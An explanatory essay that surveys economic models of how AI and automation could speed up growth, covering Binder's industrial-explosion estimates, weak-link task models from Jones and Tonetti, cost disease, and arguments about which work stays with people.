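With 80 machines in the steelworks, most of the steel piles up unused, and with 80 in the factory, most of them stand idle for lack of steel. An even split adds 50 machines to the original 100, so the economy can grow by 50% a year for as long as it keeps that split. No other split allows faster growth. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate for any number of industries.

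For a real economy, the calculation starts from the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of what every industry produces in a year. *A* holds the goods that industries use up for each unit of output, such as the steel in a machine. *D* holds the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment an industry must own for each unit of yearly output. The growth rate is *g*. The equation sets everything the economy produces equal to everything it puts back into production, with nothing left over for people to consume. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies it. In the toy economy, one new machine a year requires one machine in the factory and one in the steelworks, two in all, so *g* is 1/2.

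In the example, growth falls from 50% to 40% if a tenth of the machines wear out each year, because ten of the 50 new ones are replacements. If every machine instead needs a robot operator, and a robot takes a tenth as much to make as a machine, growth falls only to about 45%. If a robot takes as much to make as a machine, growth falls to 25%. If the economy puts 20 machines into hair salons, the other 80 can make only 40 new ones. The economy grows fastest with no salons, so whether robots can cut hair doesn't affect the maximum growth rate.

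### Binder's results

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) presents the main results of Binder's series, which grew out of a project that Karnofsky began. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. He does not assume any other new technology. Whether robots could do all the factory, building and repair work is a separate question.

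He used the US government's tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover 402 industries. For the detailed calculation he kept 398 of them and added two, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. By comparison, US manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year after inflation between 1997 and 2022, according to *Total U.S. Manufacturing*, a summary from NIST, the US standards agency. At that rate, output takes about 41 years to double.

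The series shows how the answer changes as Binder adds costs one at a time and assumes longer factory hours. In the table, "emergency" means the factories run around the clock, with stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Doubling time at current hours (years) | At emergency hours | With no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
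| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than they do now. In an economy that doubles in ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could have more than doubled elsewhere. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and the doubling time stays well under two years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he worked out delays industry by industry and got a continuous growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the simpler version's 0.63. These rates are equivalent to doubling times of about 1.0 and 1.1 years.

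This fits well with Davidson and Hadshar's answer of about a year, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears because the two estimates share an idea and some of the same data. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting that they compare factory output with factory capital.

Running every plant nonstop raises Binder's growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38, which suggests that existing equipment could produce a little over twice as much as it does now. That is well short of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed workers. To reach it, AI would have to make the machines themselves work faster, or people would have to build many more of them.

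### Doctors, lawyers and babysitters

Binder says that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is "irrelevant" to the growth rate. Personal services, like the hair salons in the toy economy, use up output without helping to make more machines. His fastest-growing economy therefore devotes a much larger share of output to construction (19.5%, compared with 4.7% today), machinery (17.1%, compared with 1.1%) and primary metals (6.7%, compared with 0.6%). Robot manufacture accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

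The claim holds for physical care. Making steel does not require anyone to help frail people out of bed, and an economy with no human workers does not need babysitters to free parents for work. The claim holds less clearly for lawyers, because Binder's tables include the services that firms buy from one another, and he assumes that machines will do those as well. Settling a dispute between a mine and its equipment supplier might affect the growth rate he calculates, while mediating between two neighbours does not. When he returns to human services in discussing tasks that resist automation, he argues that workers freed from other jobs could do those tasks.

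His small share for robots also weakens the idea that cheaper robots alone would keep speeding up growth. Even if robots and computing cost nothing, the doubling time at current hours would fall only from 1.2 years to 1.1. Factories, power stations and machine tools would also have to get cheaper for growth to keep speeding up.

### The first doubling

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, like a toy economy with most of its machines in hair salons. The United States would first have to expand the industries that make machinery and metal, and for a few years it would be short of the machines it needs to build more machines. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods might rise at first and more people might take factory jobs.

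The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition with 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses energy output as a rough measure of the whole economy's size. At current working hours, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 1.9. At emergency hours, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, but plausible construction delays and saving rates lengthen that to about four or five years.

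The transition might start with very little money. In a simpler model, investors put 13% of national output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, compound growth still doubles total output in about twelve years.

But Binder's model starts when AI and robots can already do all the work. It doesn't include the time engineers might need to make the first robots reliable, or the years before investors believe in them. Some of that time could pass before AGI arrives, if industry has already built many robots by then.

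### Production methods, computing and chips

Binder considers the assumption of 2017 methods conservative. Factories then were suited to human workers' hands and wages, and a factory designed for robots could probably produce more from the same capital. The assumption also excludes economies of scale and any new science.

The least certain cost is computing. Binder relies on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a computer could match a human brain with 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central value, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces over a hundred workers. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, the same server would replace about one. Binder replies, in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that very high computing costs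 could severely slow growth but would probably not last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

He is too confident when he claims in his essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would not significantly affect growth. In his own series, the doubling time at current hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots are ten times as expensive and computing needs are ten times as large. Growth would still be explosive by any historical standard, but each doubling would take nearly twice as long.

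One commenter on the series objected that advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to slow growth much, though he admitted that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. That is possible because the BEA reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, and he gives each detailed industry the average of its group. He therefore assigns chip factories, which have some of the most expensive equipment in the world, the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics manufacturing. Correcting this probably wouldn't overturn the result, since all electronics make up only 6.4% of his fastest-growing economy. But spending more may not speed up growth. If only a few firms know how to make a crucial machine, and its parts take years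 to produce, the growth rate depends on those firms, whatever their share of output.

### How much of its output an economy would reinvest

The yearly doubling assumes that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Binder accepts that an automated economy would also make homes, meals and other things people want. He calculates that if it reinvested half its output, the economy and its supply of consumer goods would both double every 20 months.

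The 20-month figure seems to leave out some of the factors that slow growth in his series. It is twice the ten-month doubling time he gets with emergency working hours, before construction delays. With costlier mining and energy and the construction delays included, halving the growth rate gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years.

He thinks competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries started at the same size, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, then at his growth rates the first would have about twice the production of the second after two years, a gap that a government afraid of its neighbour would notice. Another commenter wondered why anyone would want so much production, since people can buy only so many cars. Others replied that an arms race or an ideological project could use any amount.

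That answer explains why the growth might happen, but it also changes the purpose of the growth. An economy that doubles yearly to keep ahead of its rivals might do little for the people who live in it. Input-output tables also can't predict how much a country will save, and Binder says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such a strange economy. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with him, made a similar complaint about the whole project, which shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. Binder argues that a ban would be hard to maintain because some country would always be tempted to allow the robots, but this is a political forecast, and his tables provide no evidence for it.

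### Metals, oil and electricity

Mining is a small part of the economy, so even much costlier ore has little effect on Binder's growth rate. Iron and aluminium are abundant, but copper is harder to supply. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5% copper, and he estimates that they would have to use ore of about 0.37% for the economy to double and 0.15% for it to grow tenfold. Near 0.1%, the copper is held within ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it may rise a hundredfold or more. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors, though they would be somewhat bulkier.

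Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that people have already used about half of all recoverable oil, and that the rest is not enough to build an economy five times the present size with current methods. Coal would last, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar power with batteries instead, the doubling time at emergency hours would rise from about 0.9 to 1.5 years at the costs expected for 2030, not counting construction delays. With nuclear power, it would be 1.4 years. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this was not enough.

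Resource shortages therefore slow his economy but do not stop it during the first few doublings. They are also why Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need new science. With 2017 methods, machines could expand production several times over, but not indefinitely.

### Why Binder measures output instead of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at their prices, and in an industrial explosion the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Suppose an economy makes $50 worth of goods and $50 worth of care. The next year it makes twice as many goods, their price halves, and the amount and price of care stay the same. Spending is still $100, but at the old prices the output would be worth $150. Statisticians correct for such price changes, but the weight they give goods shrinks as people spend a larger share of their money on care.

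Binder avoids the choice by counting physical output. Adding tonnes of steel to kilowatt-hours of electricity also requires weights, but they make no difference at his maximum growth rate, because every industry then grows equally fast. The weights do matter in the first few years, when machinery grows much faster than electricity, so he tracks energy in that period.

He also thinks physical output is the better guide to military power, human employment and material abundance. This is most convincing for military power, since a country fights with the drones it has built, whatever their price. It is less convincing for abundance, because doubling the number of excavators does not make people twice as well off if they want more time with a nurse.

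## The view that most of the economy must be automated

On this view, growth in output can become explosive only when machines do most of the work that people pay for, including work that doesn't contribute to AI research or robot factories. If an economy doubled its steel output every year but gained no nurses, and people wanted nursing as well as steel, the shortage of nurses would increasingly determine how well off they were. The total value of what they bought would then grow far more slowly than steel output.

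People who hold this view disagree about how soon that could happen. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect the tasks left to people to hold growth back for decades. Other researchers expect AI to spread through most jobs much sooner, and think this will speed up growth more than any breakthrough in research.

### Cost disease

Suppose a worker in a furniture factory makes ten chairs a day and a care worker bathes ten people a day. If they earn the same wage, the labour in a bath costs as much as the labour in a chair. New machines then let the factory worker make a hundred chairs a day. The care worker still bathes ten people, but her employer has to match factory wages or lose her, so the labour in a bath now costs as much as the labour in ten chairs. Economists call this cost disease, an idea that came from William Baumol.

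When goods such as chairs get cheaper, people still want care such as baths, and they spend a larger share of their income on it. This shift affects growth because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending on each. If the output of goods grows by 10% a year and the output of care does not grow, the economy grows by 5% when care takes half of all spending and by 1% when it takes nine-tenths. Rapid progress in producing goods can therefore eventually lower the growth rate by reducing their share of spending.

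### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Economists make this argument exact with a task model, in which an economy combines many tasks to produce its output:

*Y* = (*α*₁*Y*₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + *α*₂*Y*₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and *α*₁ is the importance of that task, with the importance of all tasks adding up to 1. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between tasks. When σ is below 1, no quantity of one task can fully replace another, and a task in short supply becomes a weak link that limits total output.

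The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

*Y* = 1 / (*α*₁/*Y*₁ + *α*₂/*Y*₂ + …).

If manufacturing and care are equally important and the economy produces one unit of each, output is 1. Ten times as much manufacturing raises output to about 1.8, and no amount raises it above 2.

More generally, suppose that some tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy, and machines become infinitely good at them while nothing else changes. Output is then

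(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. The calculation leaves every worker in the same job, though, and output would rise further if the people whose tasks had disappeared moved to the remaining ones.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
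|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (half of all paid labour) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's rough guess at what would happen if AI did all the work that people can do on a computer. They use σ = 0.3, which implies a one-time gain of a little under a fifth. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on σ. With infinite productivity in 95% of the economy, output rises less than fourfold at σ = 0.3, but at σ = 0.75 it rises enough to count as an explosion by any standard.

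The formula also applies to smaller gains. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality. It argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the US and British economies, would raise total output by only 20%. The gain would be even smaller if weak links limit output. At σ = 0.5, it would be 11%.

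Jones and Tonetti base their σ on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. A review of those studies put the average elasticity at 0.3, while the individual estimates Jones and Tonetti cite range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, which include what firms gain by handing new tasks to machines.

They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers and related equipment has fallen to 3.0%, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, even though computers have become much more powerful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of income on it as it got cheaper. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make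 the owner 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run.

This is good evidence about machines that calculate, but weaker evidence about machines that could choose which calculation to do, since an AI that did so would be taking over the weak link. Growth could still accelerate with σ at 0.3 if the share of tasks that machines can do rose quickly enough.

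### One model with both a bottleneck and a singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that a task model can produce either steady growth or a singularity, in which growth speeds up without limit. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago.

In the steady case, machines take over a constant fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated tasks become abundant, so the human tasks limit output. But as people have fewer tasks to cover, each of those tasks gets more labour, and output per worker grows at a rate of

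*x*/(1 − σ)

a year. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this comes to about 2.4%. Growth stays at that rate even after machines do almost everything. Growth in US income per person has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the arrival of computers, and this result explains how so much automation could have left the growth rate unchanged.

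If automation stopped with people still doing 5% of tasks, *x* would fall to zero. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", which is Baumol's idea.

The singularity appears when machines do every task. Output is then *Y* = *ZK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *Z* is how much each produces. If the economy invests a share *v* of its output and a fraction *δ* of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of

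*vZ* − *δ*.

Suppose that a machine worth $100 produces $40 a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows 3% a year. If better designs double what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%. In an ordinary economy, a one-off improvement raises output once, but in this one it raises the growth rate permanently, so steady improvement makes growth accelerate. If machines also do the research that improves their own designs, output can in theory become infinite by a fixed date. No real economy could produce infinite output, but the equations show where human labour was holding growth back.

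The model therefore gives very different futures for 95% and 100% automation, but it cannot predict which level we will reach or how long it would take to automate the last 5%.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to answer the question of timing with US data. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. A farmer who bought an early combine harvester may have saved very little, but could then benefit from every better model.

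To measure this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. There are no official statistics on this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For the car industry, for example, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They also asked it to estimate what percentage of each task machines performed in each decade. They averaged the answers and call the result a "heroic measurement". For US private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

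They combined this rate with official productivity data. Since 1950, the part of productivity that has the same effect as multiplying the number of workers has grown by 2.3% a year. Automation at 1.7% a year would by itself add 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4%, so people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements together added at most −0.1% a year. This upper limit assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Total factor productivity, the growth in output that additional workers and machines can't account for, still rose by 1.2% a year, and nearly all of this must have come from better machines. Because machines account for only 35% of national income, they had to improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce that growth.

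Jones and Tonetti then found that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. Machines would have become much better at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two-thirds would have limited output. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1987, car manufacturing, retail and software would have lost at least half of their productivity growth, and the computer industry would have lost 20%.

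The 87% figure depends heavily on σ. It drops to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The automation rate is a bigger problem. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, improvements unrelated to automation could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of yearly growth, and machines need only have improved 0.1 points faster than people. Jones and Tonetti don't say how much growth would be lost in that case. They plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to estimate its error, but this won't reveal a bias that affects every run.

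Their results have also changed a lot between drafts. In the January 2026 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reprinted, machines improved at least five points a year faster than the other sources of productivity. In the March draft, machines improve at least three points a year faster than labour. In a February talk, which Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises, they attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. The 87% comes from the March draft, whose title page warns that the numbers may change.

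Jones and Tonetti released a newer version in November 2026, and it seems to use a lower σ. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two results that appear to come from it. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become a tenth as productive, output falls by 68%. The task formula gives a 68% loss at σ = 0.2 and a loss of about 39% at σ = 0.3. A lower σ would probably reduce the 87%, but the remaining human tasks would also limit output more. Jones uses the same asymmetry to warn that weak links could delay AI's benefits while making its harms come sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

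### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, letting automation produce ideas and ideas produce more automation. This feedback speeds up growth for at least the next 50 years in both of their scenarios.

In the slower scenario, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3% of them makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If people keep the 3%, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

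In the faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones showed somewhat higher numbers in slides from May 2026, including 13% growth by 2040 in this scenario. He also gave driverless cars as a reason to expect delay, since they finished a desert race in 2005 and people still do most of the driving more than 20 years later.

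In the faster scenario, the simulated economy already grows by 4.2% a year at the start, about twice the actual US rate, so the scenario begins with a change that has not yet happened. The explosion in this scenario comes about 40 years after machines start to improve as fast as the scenario assumes, so a later start would delay it.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which has much the same role as *r* in a software intelligence explosion. It is roughly

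Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + *x*/(1 − σ)) / yearly growth of output.

Φ is (0.5% + 2.4%)/3%, or about 1, in the slower scenario and about 2 in the faster one. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. A more exact calculation gives 0.95 for the slower scenario, in which case growth would settle at 19% a year in the very distant future. So even "continuing the past" puts Φ just below the threshold, and nobody has measured these inputs to within 5%. The model therefore supports the claim that acceleration would be slow at first better than it supports any claim about where it would end.

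In the journal version of his essay, which a Chinese website translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones writes that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026.

### How fast the remaining tasks will go

If automation continues at its past rate of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, halving the number of tasks left to people will take about 41 years. Critics of the slow view mostly accept the weak-links argument but dispute this rate.

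*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) replied to the January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. Coey observed that an economist of ten years ago would have recognised every part of the model. It treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. It also assumes that research works as it did before, although AI may help scientists find earlier results and choose better experiments. He suggested adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, and letting companies aim their research at whichever tasks limit output.

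Digital workers would change less than they seem to. In the model, people and machines can already replace each other completely within a task, and what matters is how good the machines are. An AI that can't turn a patient over in bed adds nothing to that task, however many copies exist. Aiming research at the bottlenecks is the more promising idea, because cost disease makes those tasks ever more expensive and so increases the reward for automating them. But care has been getting more expensive relative to goods for decades, so that reward is not new, and the past automation rate already includes whatever effort people made to mechanise care. Coey would need to explain why that effort will succeed now. He accepts that critics should build a rival model but has not built one.

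Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Past automation was slow, he argues, because every machine had to be designed for its task, but about a decade ago AI systems became able to apply what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show much effect from this change. Once human labour is no longer among the weak links, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks no longer matters.

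His evidence for the date is thin. He relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and claims that the trend will carry over to physical work. METR's tasks are done on computers, so that claim needs its own evidence. He describes the remaining work in robotics as ordinary hardware engineering, but that can still take a long time.

McCluskey and the economists also disagree about which tasks count. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include sitting up with a confused dementia patient and negotiating a delicate deal. McCluskey answers that machines may never take over dementia care, but that Elon Musk's companies don't need such care to expand. Binder said much the same about babysitters. McCluskey and Binder are right about factories, but Jones and Tonetti are measuring everything people buy, which includes a great deal of care.

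Economists can doubt that AI will soon cause explosive growth without being sceptical about AI itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation, which would still be more than twice the usual US rate.

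### Physical work as a limit on intelligence

Jones and Tonetti use the same σ between any two tasks. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, instead divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires someone or something to be present. Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, wanted a model in which both professions could state their assumptions as numbers.

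The physical sector in their model is broader than the word "physical" suggests. It includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, which take a lot of thought but happen in person. It also includes bathing a frail man and, presumably, mediation that depends on getting two neighbours into one room.

Kording and Marinescu assume that AI can fully replace people in the intelligence sector and grows as fast as computing. They combine this sector with the physical sector using an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the gains from more intelligence level off. A better lesson plan helps a teacher, but after a certain point further improvements add little because someone still has to run the class. Smarter control software reduces waste in a car factory but can't make the presses move faster than their mechanical limits allow.

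The gains could be large even if they saturate. Kording and Marinescu take the elasticity between the sectors from a study of how easily machines replace labour in US manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti give that study's range as 0.5 to 0.7. If the intelligence sector earned half of all income, infinite intelligence would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it about fivefold at 0.7. Fivefold growth over 20 years would average more than 8% a year.

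In the model, workers crowd into physical jobs as AI takes over intelligence tasks. In the main simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall as the crowding gets worse. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off. When virtual services can easily replace physical ones, output grows more, but wages do worse as automation nears completion.

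The saturation result assumes a fixed amount of physical capital. That is reasonable for a few years, but over a longer period intelligence could help build more of the physical capital that limits it, as it does in Binder's economy. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots will improve slowly. If robots improve quickly instead, the physical sector stops being a limit.

### Workers that the economy can manufacture

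A fast economy-wide takeoff, like Binder's industrial explosion, depends on an economy that can manufacture its own labour. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the case in 2023. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* reviews the arguments for and against the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

In the United States, 10% more labour raises output by roughly 6%, and 10% more capital raises it by roughly 4%. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only about 32%. Each further doubling costs more and adds the same 32%, so investment alone can't keep growth going. If the workforce doubles too, output doubles. AI that can do human jobs would allow the workforce to grow along with the number of machines, and the additional output would pay for the chips and robots.

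Growth then speeds up if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Ideas make this likely, because an economy twice as large doesn't have to invent the same machine again and can use its additional researchers and engineers to find something new. For most of history people had a slow version of this feedback, in which more food supported more people and more people had more ideas. It ended when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI workers would bring this feedback back and multiply much faster than people ever did.

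Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow adoption. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

The weak links challenge the first step of their argument. The 6% gain comes from 10% more labour of every kind, including nurses and electricians. AI that can do only desk work supplies 10% more of some kinds and none of the others, and at σ = 0.3 the gain soon fades. The argument therefore depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. In that case, growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model. The two sides differ on how long they expect this to take, which a growth model needs as an input.

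### The case that research matters less than ordinary jobs

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that AI will take over ordinary jobs across the economy before it can fully replace researchers. They expect automating those jobs to be the main source of faster growth even after that, and call this a "general automation explosion". They argue against the expectation that AI will transform science first and then everything else.

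Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research has contributed to productivity growth so far. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, research financed by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett use a separate study to estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Research and development (R&D) therefore accounts for only around 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

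This accounting probably understates how much research contributes. Firms give workers more capital partly because somebody has invented better equipment, and without new inventions each additional machine of the old kind would add less to output. Jones and Tonetti also found that nearly all the productivity growth they measured came from improving machines, although their data can't show whether researchers or factory engineers improved them. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D caused all the growth in total factor productivity, 10% more research spending would raise output by about 3%, half as much as 10% more labour would. They also concede that a technology which automated only R&D would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

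They then argue that a company selling AI workers has a far bigger market outside the laboratory, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Firms also keep only part of the value of their discoveries, because competitors copy them, so research is less attractive to automate than its benefit to society would suggest.

The argument works well for drug companies but less well for AI companies. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to sell the result, and it may care more about staying ahead of its rivals than about the size of the market. So AI companies could automate research first, even if it is a small part of the economy.

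Erdil and Barnett next argue that research takes many different skills. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified, and the others involved things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex computer use. They reason that AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so they expect it to automate those jobs before research.

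But medical research is a poor guide to AI research, because AI research needs no tissue samples. AI has since made fast progress on the other obstacles they named, such as using a computer unaided and staying coherent through a long project. Claude now writes a large share of the code at Anthropic, which suggests that at least one kind of research is being automated ahead of most ordinary work, although code is only part of that research.

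Their remaining claim is that AI research can't accelerate for long without the rest of the economy, because researchers would run short of chips for experiments. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If it were the same in AI research and computing made up half the cost, an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up the work only about fivefold. Going faster would take more chips, which would require AI throughout the chip industry and its suppliers. They add that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades, through software libraries and lately through AI, with no explosion in scientific progress.

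Manufacturing may be a poor stand-in for AI research, for which Erdil and Barnett admit they know of no good estimate. Whitfill and Wu's later estimates were 2.6 and about zero, and at 2.6 there would be no such ceiling. This evidence is too weak to support Erdil and Barnett's claim that a software-only explosion is unlikely by default. Even if they are right about chips, the most direct conclusion is that AI must take over the chip supply chain, which is much less than most of the economy.

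## The view that some work will stay with people

Hearing confession might stay with priests because machines cannot do it well, because penitents want a priest, or because the church forbids machines to do it. People who expect some work to stay human often do not distinguish between these reasons. The distinction matters because the reasons would last for different lengths of time. Better machines can remove the first, but they may not change what people want or what the rules allow.

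### Tasks too complex for machines

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled the claim that there will always be something machines can't do. They break work into tasks much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing a confused face. They measure a task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do it. Adding numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. In their model, machines can at any moment do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

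In one version of the model, complexity has no upper limit. If the simplest task has complexity 1, the share of tasks above level *I* is

*I*^(−*λ*).

If *λ* is 0.3, people lose about half of their remaining tasks each time the level rises tenfold, but they never lose all of them. A smaller *λ* gives a thicker tail, meaning that more tasks are very complex. In the other version, complexity has a maximum, which machines reach on a definite date.

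Wages can collapse before that date. Suppose the economy has ten times as much machine capacity as labour, and σ is 0.2. Wages then rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, and fall about 85% from that peak by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9%, but those tasks don't need all the workers, and the surplus workers must compete directly with machines.

Building more machines makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. With an unlimited tail and the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, including σ = 0.5, their formulas give these long-run results:

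| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation raises wages up to a rate of 9%, by the same formula that Aghion and colleagues used for output per worker. Above that rate, investment can't keep up with automation. The 18% is also the simulated economy's eventual growth rate, which is far above any on record, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

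If task complexity has a maximum, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

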